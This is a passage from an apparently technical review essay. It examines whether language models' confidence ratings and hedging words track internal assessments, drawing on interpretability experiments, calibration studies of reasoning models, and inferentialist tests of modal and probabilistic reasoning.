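The drop from 70% to 40% is good evidence that the rating depends on something stored at the newline. The remaining 40% suggests that later tokens normally add something by attending to the answer themselves. Many of those tokens come after the request, so computation on request may also contribute. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored confidence as the dominant route in the settings they studied, and allow that there may be others.

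There is also some doubt about whether the model makes its assessment while answering, because in these experiments it read an answer that was already in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, since a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, whoever wrote it. But that text was different when the model originally wrote its answers, because the prompt then began with the instructions for the rating. The experiments show that the model forms an assessment without being asked to when it reads a finished answer that the prompt presents as the model's own.

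### More than log-probabilities

To find out what the newline's activations contain, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict the ratings of 3,000 answers. They used regressions and measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in ratings that a regression accounts for on answers it was not fitted to. One regression used six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together these explained 10% of the variation. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%:

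$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

Elsewhere, the paper reports an *R*² of about 0.75 for the newline's activations alone, and does not explain why the two figures differ. Overlap with the log-probabilities can't account for the difference, because a regression on both sets of measurements should do about as well as one on the activations alone, but it reached only 0.48. The likely cause is the penalty that such regressions place on large weights to avoid fitting noise. The first analysis fixed the penalty at 1, while the second used the value that worked best for another position in the prompt. With thousands of activations and only 3,000 answers, this choice can change the result greatly. With either figure, the activations explain several times as much as the log-probabilities.

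Results at the colon just before the answer are further evidence that the ratings are not a simple readout of the answer's probabilities. The model computes the probabilities for the first word of its answer at that colon, so if the ratings were a readout of them, interventions there should change the ratings. Steering, patching and noising there had no effect, and the activations explained only about 20% of the variation in ratings. This evidence is weaker for longer answers, because the model computes the probabilities of later tokens at the answer's own tokens.

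These results do not rule out a broader first-order account. The six measures describe only the tokens of one answer, but a model can spread its confidence in an answer over several wordings, as the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris" showed. If the newline's activations reflect how strongly the model prefers Canberra to Sydney across all wordings, they would explain more than the log-probabilities do, yet the rating would still report the preference that produced the answer. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed to include agreement between repeated answers as a baseline.

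Other work suggests that ratings do not track that preference closely either. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no relation between stated confidence and agreement in small Qwen2.5 models. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it rated an answer right after giving it, but a measure based on many sampled responses remained reliable. Making the model reason at length before its final answer greatly improved its ratings. An assessment formed right after a quick answer may therefore miss uncertainty that would appear if the model explored the alternatives.

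A rating can contain more than log-probabilities and still be a worse guide to the truth. In Gemma 3 27B, the mean log-probability of an answer predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. First-order signals can also be quite sophisticated. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave image-reading models simple tasks, such as judging which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. Among equally difficult images, the model was more likely to be correct when the gap was wider. As the images became easier, the gap grew on correct answers and shrank on errors.

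We would expect this pattern if the model chose by a noisy internal measure of the evidence. Noise could then cause an error on an easy image only by pushing that measure just past the decision boundary. The full pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning, so the result doesn't show that log-probabilities work this way for every kind of question.

### Other models, prompts and questions

The main findings do not depend on one prompt or model. Kumaran and colleagues found that the newline played the same role when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, although steering had a weaker effect.

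They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline changed its ratings too, though the swaps raised low ratings more than they lowered high ones. This may be because the model rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variety among the high ratings. Noising the newline had no effect. Information about the rating built up during the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the model could probably still get it from there when the newline's activations were missing.

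Still, the experimenters tested only three open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and kept the wording of each prompt fixed. Even rearranging the prompt changed Gemma's ratings. Those it gave when the instructions came first correlated at only 0.63 with those it gave when they came last.

### Recognising wrong answers

If a model evaluates its answer separately from producing it, it should sometimes judge that answer to be wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this by having Gemma 3 27B answer a trivia question and rate its confidence. They then showed it the answer again, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer a second time. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

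Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could never recognise an error, because a model that always writes the most probable token has, by definition, the most confidence in what it wrote. This argument works for a choice between two options, where the more probable one always has a probability of at least one half. On an open question, the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, and a system with only this number could sensibly conclude that its answer was probably wrong. So a model could reject some of its own answers without a separate evaluation.

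Better evidence comes from what predicted the model's verdicts on whether its answers were correct. Among its wrong answers, log-probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while its earlier confidence ratings reached 0.74. Over all answers, a probe on the newline's activations, which came before the question about correctness, predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.99. The ratings seem to reflect only part of what the model has computed by the newline.

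The newline's activations also influenced the verdicts. When the experimenters replaced the answer's input vectors with averages, the model could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the newline's activations at layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. But removing only the newline's activations did not impair it. The answer's last token appears to carry the same information, since removing both tokens' activations impaired the ability more at some layers than removing the last token's alone. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

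In another test, the model judged wrong answers that the experimenters had supplied. It was better at rejecting these than its own errors, and better still when they were unrelated to the question. This suggests that the model evaluates how well an answer fits a question, and can do so for answers it did not produce. The result supports the idea of an internal assessment more than the idea that a confidence statement describes what went on in the model while it was answering, as the student's memory of a shaky answer does.

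The evaluation may even contain some information about the right answer. The model's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. When the model changed a wrong answer, its confidence ratings were barely better than chance at predicting whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.52), while the activations at the newline were somewhat better (0.61).

### Being right and being ready to commit

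The prompt asks for an estimate of whether the answer is correct, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) casts doubt on whether the model's internal assessment is such an estimate. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only then offered them the choice between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". If a rating estimates correctness, it should predict this choice only to the extent that it predicts correctness. The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Log-probabilities predicted both about equally well.

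This gap alone proves little, because if a model estimated correctness and withheld every answer below some cut-off, its estimates would also predict its choices better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of four models' ratings that their log-probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold the answer (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This method treats log-probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. That is reasonable for these four models, whose log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than their ratings did, but less reasonable for models that reason at length, whose ratings often did better.

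The activations in Gemma 4 31B supported the same conclusion. Right after the answer, one probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the two probes used nearly unrelated directions. Some connection between confidence and the choice is expected, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that steering a model's confidence changed how often it declined to answer. The new results also suggest that part of what the model reports as confidence is a readiness to stand by its answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

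A defender of the view can accept this, because readiness to commit is also an internal state and the rating would still report it. But the rating would then partly report something other than what its words suggest. A user would take "Almost certain" to mean that the answer is very likely to be true, while on Kumaran's account it may mainly mean that the model will not withdraw the answer.

### From ratings to "probably"

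In all of these experiments, the model was asked for a rating. The answers in the original study were only a few tokens long, and Kumaran and colleagues checked that none contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", because otherwise the steering vector might have captured hedging instead of confidence. Their results therefore include no case of a model hedging without being asked to.

One reply is that the ratings were themselves probability words, so steering the model from "Unlikely" to "Highly likely" changes which of these words it writes. The newline also mattered in much the same way when the model gave numbers, so the signal doesn't seem specific to one set of words. The steering result does show that an internal assessment can determine a model's choice between probability words. However, the prompt listed the phrases in order with a range of probabilities next to each, so the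 model could treat them as points on a scale. In ordinary writing, the model has no instruction to express its confidence and no list matching words to probabilities.

Word order is a further problem for this view. The assessment that these experiments found forms only after the answer, too late to affect the hedge in "probably Canberra". The experiments found only a weak trace of the later rating at the colon before the answer, where a hedge would have to begin, and interventions there had no effect on it. If "probably" reflects an assessment here, it must be a different one.

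The evidence applies more directly to hedges that come after the answer, as in "Canberra, I think". It may also apply to models that reason first, because such a model may have written "Canberra" several times before it begins the final reply with "probably". In Magistral, information about the later rating was present by the end of the reasoning. An experimenter could test the connection by applying the same steering vector at that point and letting the model write its reply freely. If the vector changed how often the model hedged without changing the answer, the mechanism behind the ratings would also influence spontaneous hedges.

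Kumaran and colleagues did not test what happens when a user tells the model to sound confident. They note that such an instruction could change either the assessment at the newline or only the step that turns the assessment into words. If it changed only the second step, a model could write "certainly" while its assessment remained as uncertain as before.

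## The view that hedging words follow habits of speech

One view of hedging is that a model writes "perhaps" and "I think" because people write them in similar places and because its training rewarded a certain tone. The words then need not vary with the model's confidence. An instruction to sound confident, for example, might change the words without changing the model's assessment of the answer, and training could do the same permanently.

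Researchers seldom hold this view in its pure form. Ulmer and colleagues write that a model's wording is biased "not (only)" by its uncertainty but also by its "training data and context". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, call the doubts that models voice while reasoning a "linguistic habit", but they mean a habit of putting real internal uncertainty into words. Listeners can learn something from "I think" if a speaker has a habit of saying it only when unsure, but not if the speaker begins every opinion with it. Evidence that a model has learned to hedge, or that it hedges more to some audiences, is consistent with both kinds of habit. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the hedges vary with confidence when everything else stays the same.

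### What models learn from text

Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in several kinds of text. The number 100 is especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who are absolutely sure of something, while 50 is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They then compared how often each epistemic marker appeared in these texts and in the answers of six commercial models. The rankings correlated moderately, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) of 0.33 to 0.53. The habit view predicts this correlation, but so does the rival view, because a model that used every marker correctly would probably still use the common ones most often. Ulmer and colleagues don't know whether the models were trained on these texts.

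Their role-playing experiment is stronger evidence because it kept the questions fixed. The models answered 250 trivia questions in roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed no uncertainty, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In strict hierarchies, such as citizen and monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The relation between wording and correctness also varied across models and roles. It ranged from a perfect match, with strengthening words such as "certainly" on right answers and weakening words on wrong ones, to cases where the models tended to do the reverse.

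A model's ability to answer a trivia question presumably doesn't depend on whether a monarch is asking, so something other than confidence must have increased the hedging. People also hedge more when they speak to superiors. But someone who hedges more with her boss may still hedge most on the questions she finds hardest, and the same could be true of a model.

### What raters reward

Later stages of training may discourage hedging. Developers fine-tune models on example conversations, and Ulmer and colleagues found that strengthening words outnumbered weakening ones in three of the four collections they examined, although many of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. Developers then often train the model against a reward model, a second network trained on human ratings to score answers. As Ulmer and colleagues relate, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models scored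 plain statements higher than statements with strengthening words, and gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. Language models rarely wrote epistemic markers and used strengthening ones more often when they did, though models without this kind of training showed less of that bias. In 2025, Leng and colleagues found a similar preference for confident answers in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on preference data.

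Hedges can be informative even if they are disliked. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 1, a hedged correct answer 0.7, a hedged wrong answer 0 and a plain wrong answer −0.3. If the model is right with probability *p*, a plain answer scores 1.3*p* − 0.3 on average and a hedged answer 0.7*p*. The model does best to hedge whenever *p* is below 0.5, although hedging loses 0.3 points when the answer turns out to be right. But if hedging always lowers the score by 0.3, even on wrong answers, the plain answer scores higher at every *p*, so the model does best never to hedge. An average preference for plain statements is compatible with both cases, so one has to look at how models use their hedges.

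### Consistency by a model's own standard

Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if they use them differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly". Readers could still learn what "perhaps" means in that model's answers if the model always used it at about the same level of confidence.

To measure this, Liu and Cohan define the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a marker *E*, for a model *M* and a dataset *D*, as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain *E*:

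$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s \in S_E}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

Here *S_E* is the set of sentences that contain the marker in *M*'s answers to the questions in *D*, |*S_E*| is its size, and conf(*s*) is the model's confidence in sentence *s*, estimated from 20 further answers.

Suppose a model writes "perhaps" in five sentences when answering trivia questions, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The MIC of "perhaps" is then 3.0/5 = 0.6. If five new trivia sentences with "perhaps" have the same confidences, a reader who takes the word to mean 0.6 will be off by 0.16 on average. On a science quiz, however, the confidences might be 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85. The MIC of "perhaps" would be 0.9 there, so the same reader would be off by 0.3 on average.

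Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets that included obscure facts, science exams and logical relations between sentences. They kept only markers that occurred at least ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. They told the models to hedge according to their uncertainty, with at most one marker per sentence, so these hedges were not spontaneous.

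They used seven measures. Two are average errors like those in the example, one within a task and the other across tasks. Two are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), one for a marker's MICs across datasets and the other for the MICs of different markers within a dataset. The fifth is a rank correlation, which shows whether the markers keep the same order across datasets. The last two correlate MICs with the model's accuracy on each dataset and with how faithful its wording is when one reads the markers as people do. The table gives results for seven of the models on four of these measures, including two versions of the rank correlation.

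| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread of markers within a dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
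| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

All 13 models had a larger error across tasks (0.12 to 0.29) than within a task (0.08 to 0.16). A reader who learned what a model's "perhaps" means on one kind of question would therefore misjudge it on another.

The small errors within a task are only weak evidence that a model's hedges track its confidence. If a model were about 90% confident in nearly everything it wrote, every marker would have a MIC near 0.9, and the errors would be tiny even if it chose its hedges at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest error and also one of the smallest spreads between markers. Across the 13 models, the spread within a dataset ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. With an average MIC of 0.7, a spread of 0.2 means a standard deviation of only 0.14, although the models' confidence in single sentences generally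 ranged from 0 to 1. So most of the variation in confidence is among sentences that share a marker.

### How much of the order is real

For most models, the markers seemed to rank in a similar order from task to task when unhedged sentences were included. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

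To see how one item can have this effect, suppose that unhedged sentences rank first on two datasets, but that "likely", "perhaps" and "possibly" follow in that order on one dataset and in the opposite order on the other. The rank correlation is 0.2 over all four items, even though it is −1 over the three hedges alone. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. That difference is informative, but it doesn't show that "perhaps" and "probably" have separate meanings.

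Results for individual words in Qwen3-32B are somewhat more favourable. "Possibly" had a lower MIC than "probably" on all 11 datasets, as an English speaker would expect. The gap was 0.43 on a test of spotting false answers, but only 0.04 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The MIC values were much less consistent than this ordering. "Possibly" went with more agreement on science exam questions (a MIC of 0.86) than "probably" did on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works (0.66).

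One likely reason is that MICs tend to be higher on easier tasks. For several models, their correlation with accuracy across datasets was above 0.6. If a model uses a similar mix of hedges on easy and hard tasks, all its markers will have high MICs on the easy ones, whatever the words mean. The instruction to hedge may encourage this. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although none of its further answers contradicted this.

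However, near-synonyms such as "likely" and "probably" should have nearly the same MIC, so small estimation errors can reverse their order. Some rankings were stable even without the unhedged sentences, notably those of Llama 3.3 70B (0.80) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.78). Liu and Cohan also found that the MICs of larger models tend to form several clusters, while those of smaller models mostly have one dominant peak. Larger models may therefore distinguish a few levels of confidence, though these levels are close together and each covers many words.

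Measurement errors may also have narrowed the gaps. The model that extracted the markers counted "often" as a marker in a sentence about cold oceans, where the word describes frequency, not the speaker's confidence. Hedged sentences are also harder to contradict. An answer that names Canberra contradicts "It is Sydney", but arguably not "It might be Sydney". If the model that judged contradictions read sentences this literally, its judgments would have made the confidence values for weak hedges too high.

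### Reasoning models that sound unsure

Pressure towards plain statements can't explain how all current models hedge, because some reasoning models hedge a great deal in the text they write before answering. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of each step with the model's confidence at that step. They tested seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. One of their three main prompts didn't mention hedging. The other two asked the model to match its wording to its confidence, but on average this left the match almost unchanged.

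Another model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence in three ways: from token probabilities weighted with the help of hidden states, from log-probabilities alone, and from agreement among ten continuations that they sampled from the same point in the reasoning. The faithfulness of a step *s* is

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

where *D* is its decisiveness and *C* the estimated confidence. A step that sounds 0.5 decisive when confidence is 0.9 has a faithfulness of 0.6.

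The most useful comparison is between two ordinary chat models and versions of them trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while two estimates of its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 and from 0.74 to 0.79. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one estimate of its confidence hardly changed and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The training made both models sound much less sure without making them much less confident, which is strong evidence that training can set the amount of hedging independently of confidence.

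It is less clear whether reasoning models generally express too little confidence. QwQ-32B's average decisiveness over five tasks was 0.63, below all three estimates of its confidence (0.69, 0.76 and 0.81). An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 had a decisiveness of 0.72, in the middle of its three estimates. These gaps also depend on how one converts each estimate to a scale from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues divided their log-probability measure by 8 and capped the result at 1, so a different divisor would have changed the gap. Using the same scale to compare a model before and after training largely avoids this problem.

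A model can express less confidence than it has and still sound too sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, QwQ-32B answered 11% correctly with an average decisiveness of 0.55. Wording that faithfully reflected the model's own confidence would also have been badly overconfident.

### "Wait" and "maybe"

Hedges in reasoning can nevertheless predict whether the final answer is right. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) examined the reasoning of seven models on three multiple-choice tests, using a separate list of hedging phrases for each model. When the reasoning contained no hedge, the answer was correct 96.1% of the time (1,330 of 1,384 cases), compared with roughly 80% for all questions. When it contained at least one, the answer was still correct in about three quarters of cases, so a hedge is only weak evidence of an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash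 was an exception, as only seven of its reasoning traces had no hedge, and four of those led to correct answers. For this model and two others, Pandey and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit some hedges.

Easy questions need less reasoning, and shorter traces tend to contain fewer hedges, so length might explain the result. Pandey and colleagues therefore also scored each trace by *h*/(*v* + 1), where *h* is the number of hedges and *v* is the number of phrases that introduce a check, such as "let me verify". This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75 for correctness, compared with 0.70 for length alone and 0.75 for the confidence the models stated when asked. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the result, but the hedges could still follow some feature of the question that makes errors likely, such as an unfamiliar term, without reflecting any estimate of confidence.

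Other evidence suggests that many voiced doubts are misplaced. Kim and colleagues looked at cases in which reasoning models questioned an earlier step although no error had become visible. On average across four models, only 24.4% of these doubts fell on reasoning that was wrong, with a range from 15.8% to 37.3%. The rest interrupted reasoning that was on the right track. The doubts could still carry information. If only a tenth of the reasoning had been wrong to begin with, for example, they would have fallen on wrong reasoning more than twice as often as random doubts.

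Models can also keep hedging after their answer is largely settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer at once. The probability of the answer usually jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. In Gemma 4 26B the jump came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the task, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Sentences with hedges and renewed checks remained frequent after the jump, but the answer's probability barely changed.

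Before the jump, the models were often actually uncertain. They sometimes first settled on a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69 in gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, and later abandoned it. A model can therefore write "maybe" both while the answer is still open and after it has settled on one. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems on which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence, so the pattern may differ on questions that a model can answer immediately or never resolves.

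A late doubt might still serve a purpose, as when someone checks a sum she is confident about. To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed half of the later numbers, the model gave a different answer in 28% of cases, so it still used that part of its reasoning to some extent.

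Kim and colleagues also took failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models without reasoning training, cut them off partway, and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before the models continued. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When the attempts were cut off 90% of the way through, the models almost never reached the right answer without an inserted doubt. The researchers wrote these doubts, so a "wait" can make a model check its work and improve its answer even when the word doesn't express any uncertainty the model already had.

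They also found that about 800 training examples are enough to teach a model to voice such doubts or to stop voicing them. This fits the view that hedging is a habit, but a model could also learn this quickly if it already had a signal of uncertainty and the examples only taught it to mention that signal.

### Agreement is only an estimate of confidence

In criticizing the models, Liu and Cohan assume that agreement between repeated answers measures the models' confidence. Gani and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the measure. Across whole reasoning traces, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from log-probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from sampling.

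The higher figure isn't necessarily the better one. Log-probabilities depend on the wording as well as the claim, and a sentence that begins with "maybe" may leave more ways to continue than a flat statement does, so the hedge itself could produce part of the correlation. Agreement rises when one samples at a lower temperature (a setting that makes the model choose its most probable words more often), even though the model has no more information. It also misses any uncertainty about an answer that the model gives every time.

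That last kind of doubt matters because elicited ratings seem to draw on an internal assessment that differs from agreement among repeated answers. Spontaneous hedges might follow that assessment and still look inconsistent by Liu and Cohan's measure. An experimenter could test this by computing each marker's average from a probe trained on such assessments, instead of from repeated answers, and checking whether "perhaps" and "probably" then separate more clearly.

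## The view that understanding these words is drawing the right inferences

The tests so far compare a model's words with some measure of its confidence, and the results depend heavily on the measure. Inferentialists avoid this problem because they hold that a word's meaning consists in the inferences it licenses. Someone who accepts "It will probably rain" should also accept "It might rain", but should not conclude "It will certainly rain". On this view, a model that reliably drew such inferences would understand "probably", even if nothing inside it corresponded to the word.

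### Meaning as inference

The best-known inferentialist is the philosopher Robert Brandom. He starts from material inferences, which are good because of what their ordinary words mean rather than because of their logical form. Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Brandom draws, gives the example "This is an apple, so it is a fruit". Sellars and Brandom think this inference is good as it stands, though many logicians would say it leaves out the premise that all apples are fruit.

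Brandom gives modal words the special role of stating openly the inferences people already rely on when they describe things. *Handout for Week 9*, a set of course notes, presents his argument that describing something, as opposed to merely labelling it, requires knowing what follows from the description. For instance, someone who describes a coin as copper takes it that the coin conducts electricity and would still do so in other circumstances, such as in another room. When she says "Copper must conduct electricity", she states openly what she was already relying on. Corfield, in *Brandon on modality*, quotes Brandom's conclusion that anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already knows how to do everything that using modal words requires.

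This argument is about alethic modals, which describe how things could or must be, regardless of what anyone knows. The "probably" in "probably Canberra" is different, because it depends on somebody's information. An inferentialist could extend the account by saying that "probably *p*" allows listeners to conclude that *p* is possible and to plan for it, but not to rule out the alternative.

Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's theory to language models in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024). They point out that models learn which sentences follow from which by training on text, without anyone programming in rules of logic. The theory doesn't require a speaker to have intentions or sense organs, so one can apply it to a model without first settling whether the model has a mind. When a model writes that a claim is true, they interpret the model as expressing a commitment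 to the claim within the conversation.

Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom's theory, which deals with whole propositions, is an imperfect fit for models, which compute with continuous vectors. They also leave open whether models use concepts in reasoning. Brandom distinguishes the inferences speakers draw from those they ought to draw, so applying his theory to a model requires a standard for which inferences are correct. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that human feedback provides this standard during training, because poor ratings act as sanctions. But reward models trained on such ratings have scored plain statements higher than hedged ones. If ratings determined what is correct, a model that dropped every "probably" might count as using the word well. It seems better to take the standard from English speakers in general and test whether models meet it.

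### "Might not" and "not must"

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) began this line of testing in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested 29 models on 20 patterns of inference with "if", "might", "must" and related words. For each pattern they wrote ordinary examples and examples with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that general knowledge wouldn't help.

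On the patterns whose validity nobody disputes, guessing would get 50% correct. When the models had to answer immediately, Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 89.5% correct. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o from 79.7% to 88.7% and Mistral 7B from 49.2% to 70.3%. But almost all the models accepted some plain fallacies when answering immediately. For example, they inferred from "The envelope might be upstairs and it might be under a bed" that it might be both.

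A model that makes mistakes could still be using a word in a consistent but unusual way. Contradictory answers are a bigger problem for an inferentialist, because no single meaning fits them. Consider these three inferences:

1. Fido is inside, or else he must be in the garden. It isn't true that he must be in the garden. So Fido is inside.
2. Fido might not be in the garden. So it isn't true that he must be in the garden.
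3. Fido is inside, or else he must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So Fido is inside.

The GPT-4 models accepted inferences of the first two kinds and rejected the third. But accepting the first two commits one to the third, because the second lets us infer "not must" from "might not", and the first then lets us infer "Fido is inside". The models still contradicted themselves when they reasoned step by step. When Holliday and colleagues asked leading models all three questions in one conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent, at a rate that depended on the order of the questions.

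People tend to reject the first inference too. Suppose you know only that Fido is either inside or in the garden. It seems right to say that he is inside or else must be in the garden. It isn't true that he must be in the garden, because he might be inside. But you can't conclude that he is inside. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the pattern "A or B, not B, so A", which the first inference resembles and the third doesn't. If so, the models were following the form of the sentences and not the meaning of "must".

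*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. It found that many models still change their answers when only the wording of the question changes. But it used different patterns, most of them with "probably", so its results don't show whether newer models still contradict themselves about Fido.

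### "Probably" and the lottery

Hasan and colleagues generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates covering ten valid and three invalid inference patterns. In a typical prompt, the premise is that Savir will probably be at the party, and the question is whether it is true that he might be there. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the first word of each answer, so the results mostly describe quick judgements.

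One of the invalid patterns goes from "probably *p*" and "probably *q*" to "probably *p* and *q*". For example, a lottery has three tickets with equal chances, and exactly one will win. Tickets 1 and 2 will each probably lose, since each has a 2/3 probability of losing. But both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which has a probability of 1/3, so it is false that they will probably both lose.

Requiring a higher probability for "probably" doesn't help. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, yet they can't all lose.

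The models did worse on this pattern than on any other, with 42.8% of answers correct. When the question contained no negation, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected the inference every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always did. For other models, the result depended on the example. Qwen3-14B always rejected the inference when two people would each probably be at a party, but only 4% of the time when one person would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96.5% of the time in the first example and 56.5% in the second.

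Hasan and colleagues treat this as a change of wording that does not affect the logic. But readers would assume that the presentation is at the event and that whoever gives it attends. "He attends and gives a presentation" is then as likely as "He gives a presentation", which is probable according to the premises. So the conclusion follows, given what people know about presentations. This is a material inference of the kind Sellars and Brandom describe, and an inferentialist might count drawing it as a sign of understanding.

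### The competence floor

A model can get many yes-or-no questions right by favouring one answer. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues asked each question in an affirmative form, such as "Is it true that...?", and in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?". They expect "yes" to the affirmative form and "no" to the negated form when the inference is valid, and the opposite answers when it is invalid.

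They then calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct. The competence floor is the lower of the two:

$$\text{Floor} = \min\bigl(\mathrm{Acc}(\text{Yes}),\ \mathrm{Acc}(\text{No})\bigr)$$

Acc(Yes) is the average of the accuracies on valid inferences with affirmative questions and invalid inferences with negated ones. Acc(No) is the average for the other two combinations. The floor is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 0.5 for random guessing, and 1 for perfect answers.

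Qwen3-0.6B shows why this is useful. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, slightly better than chance, but it was answering "yes" to nearly everything. Where "yes" was correct, it scored 0.997 and 0.878, an average of 0.94. Where "no" was correct, it scored 0.160 and 0.030, an average of 0.095, which is its floor.

| Model | Valid, affirmative (yes) | Invalid, negated (yes) | Valid, negated (no) | Invalid, affirmative (no) | Floor | Floor on affirmative questions only |
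|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.372 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.994 | 0.491 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.248 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.239 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.997 | 0.878 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.030 |

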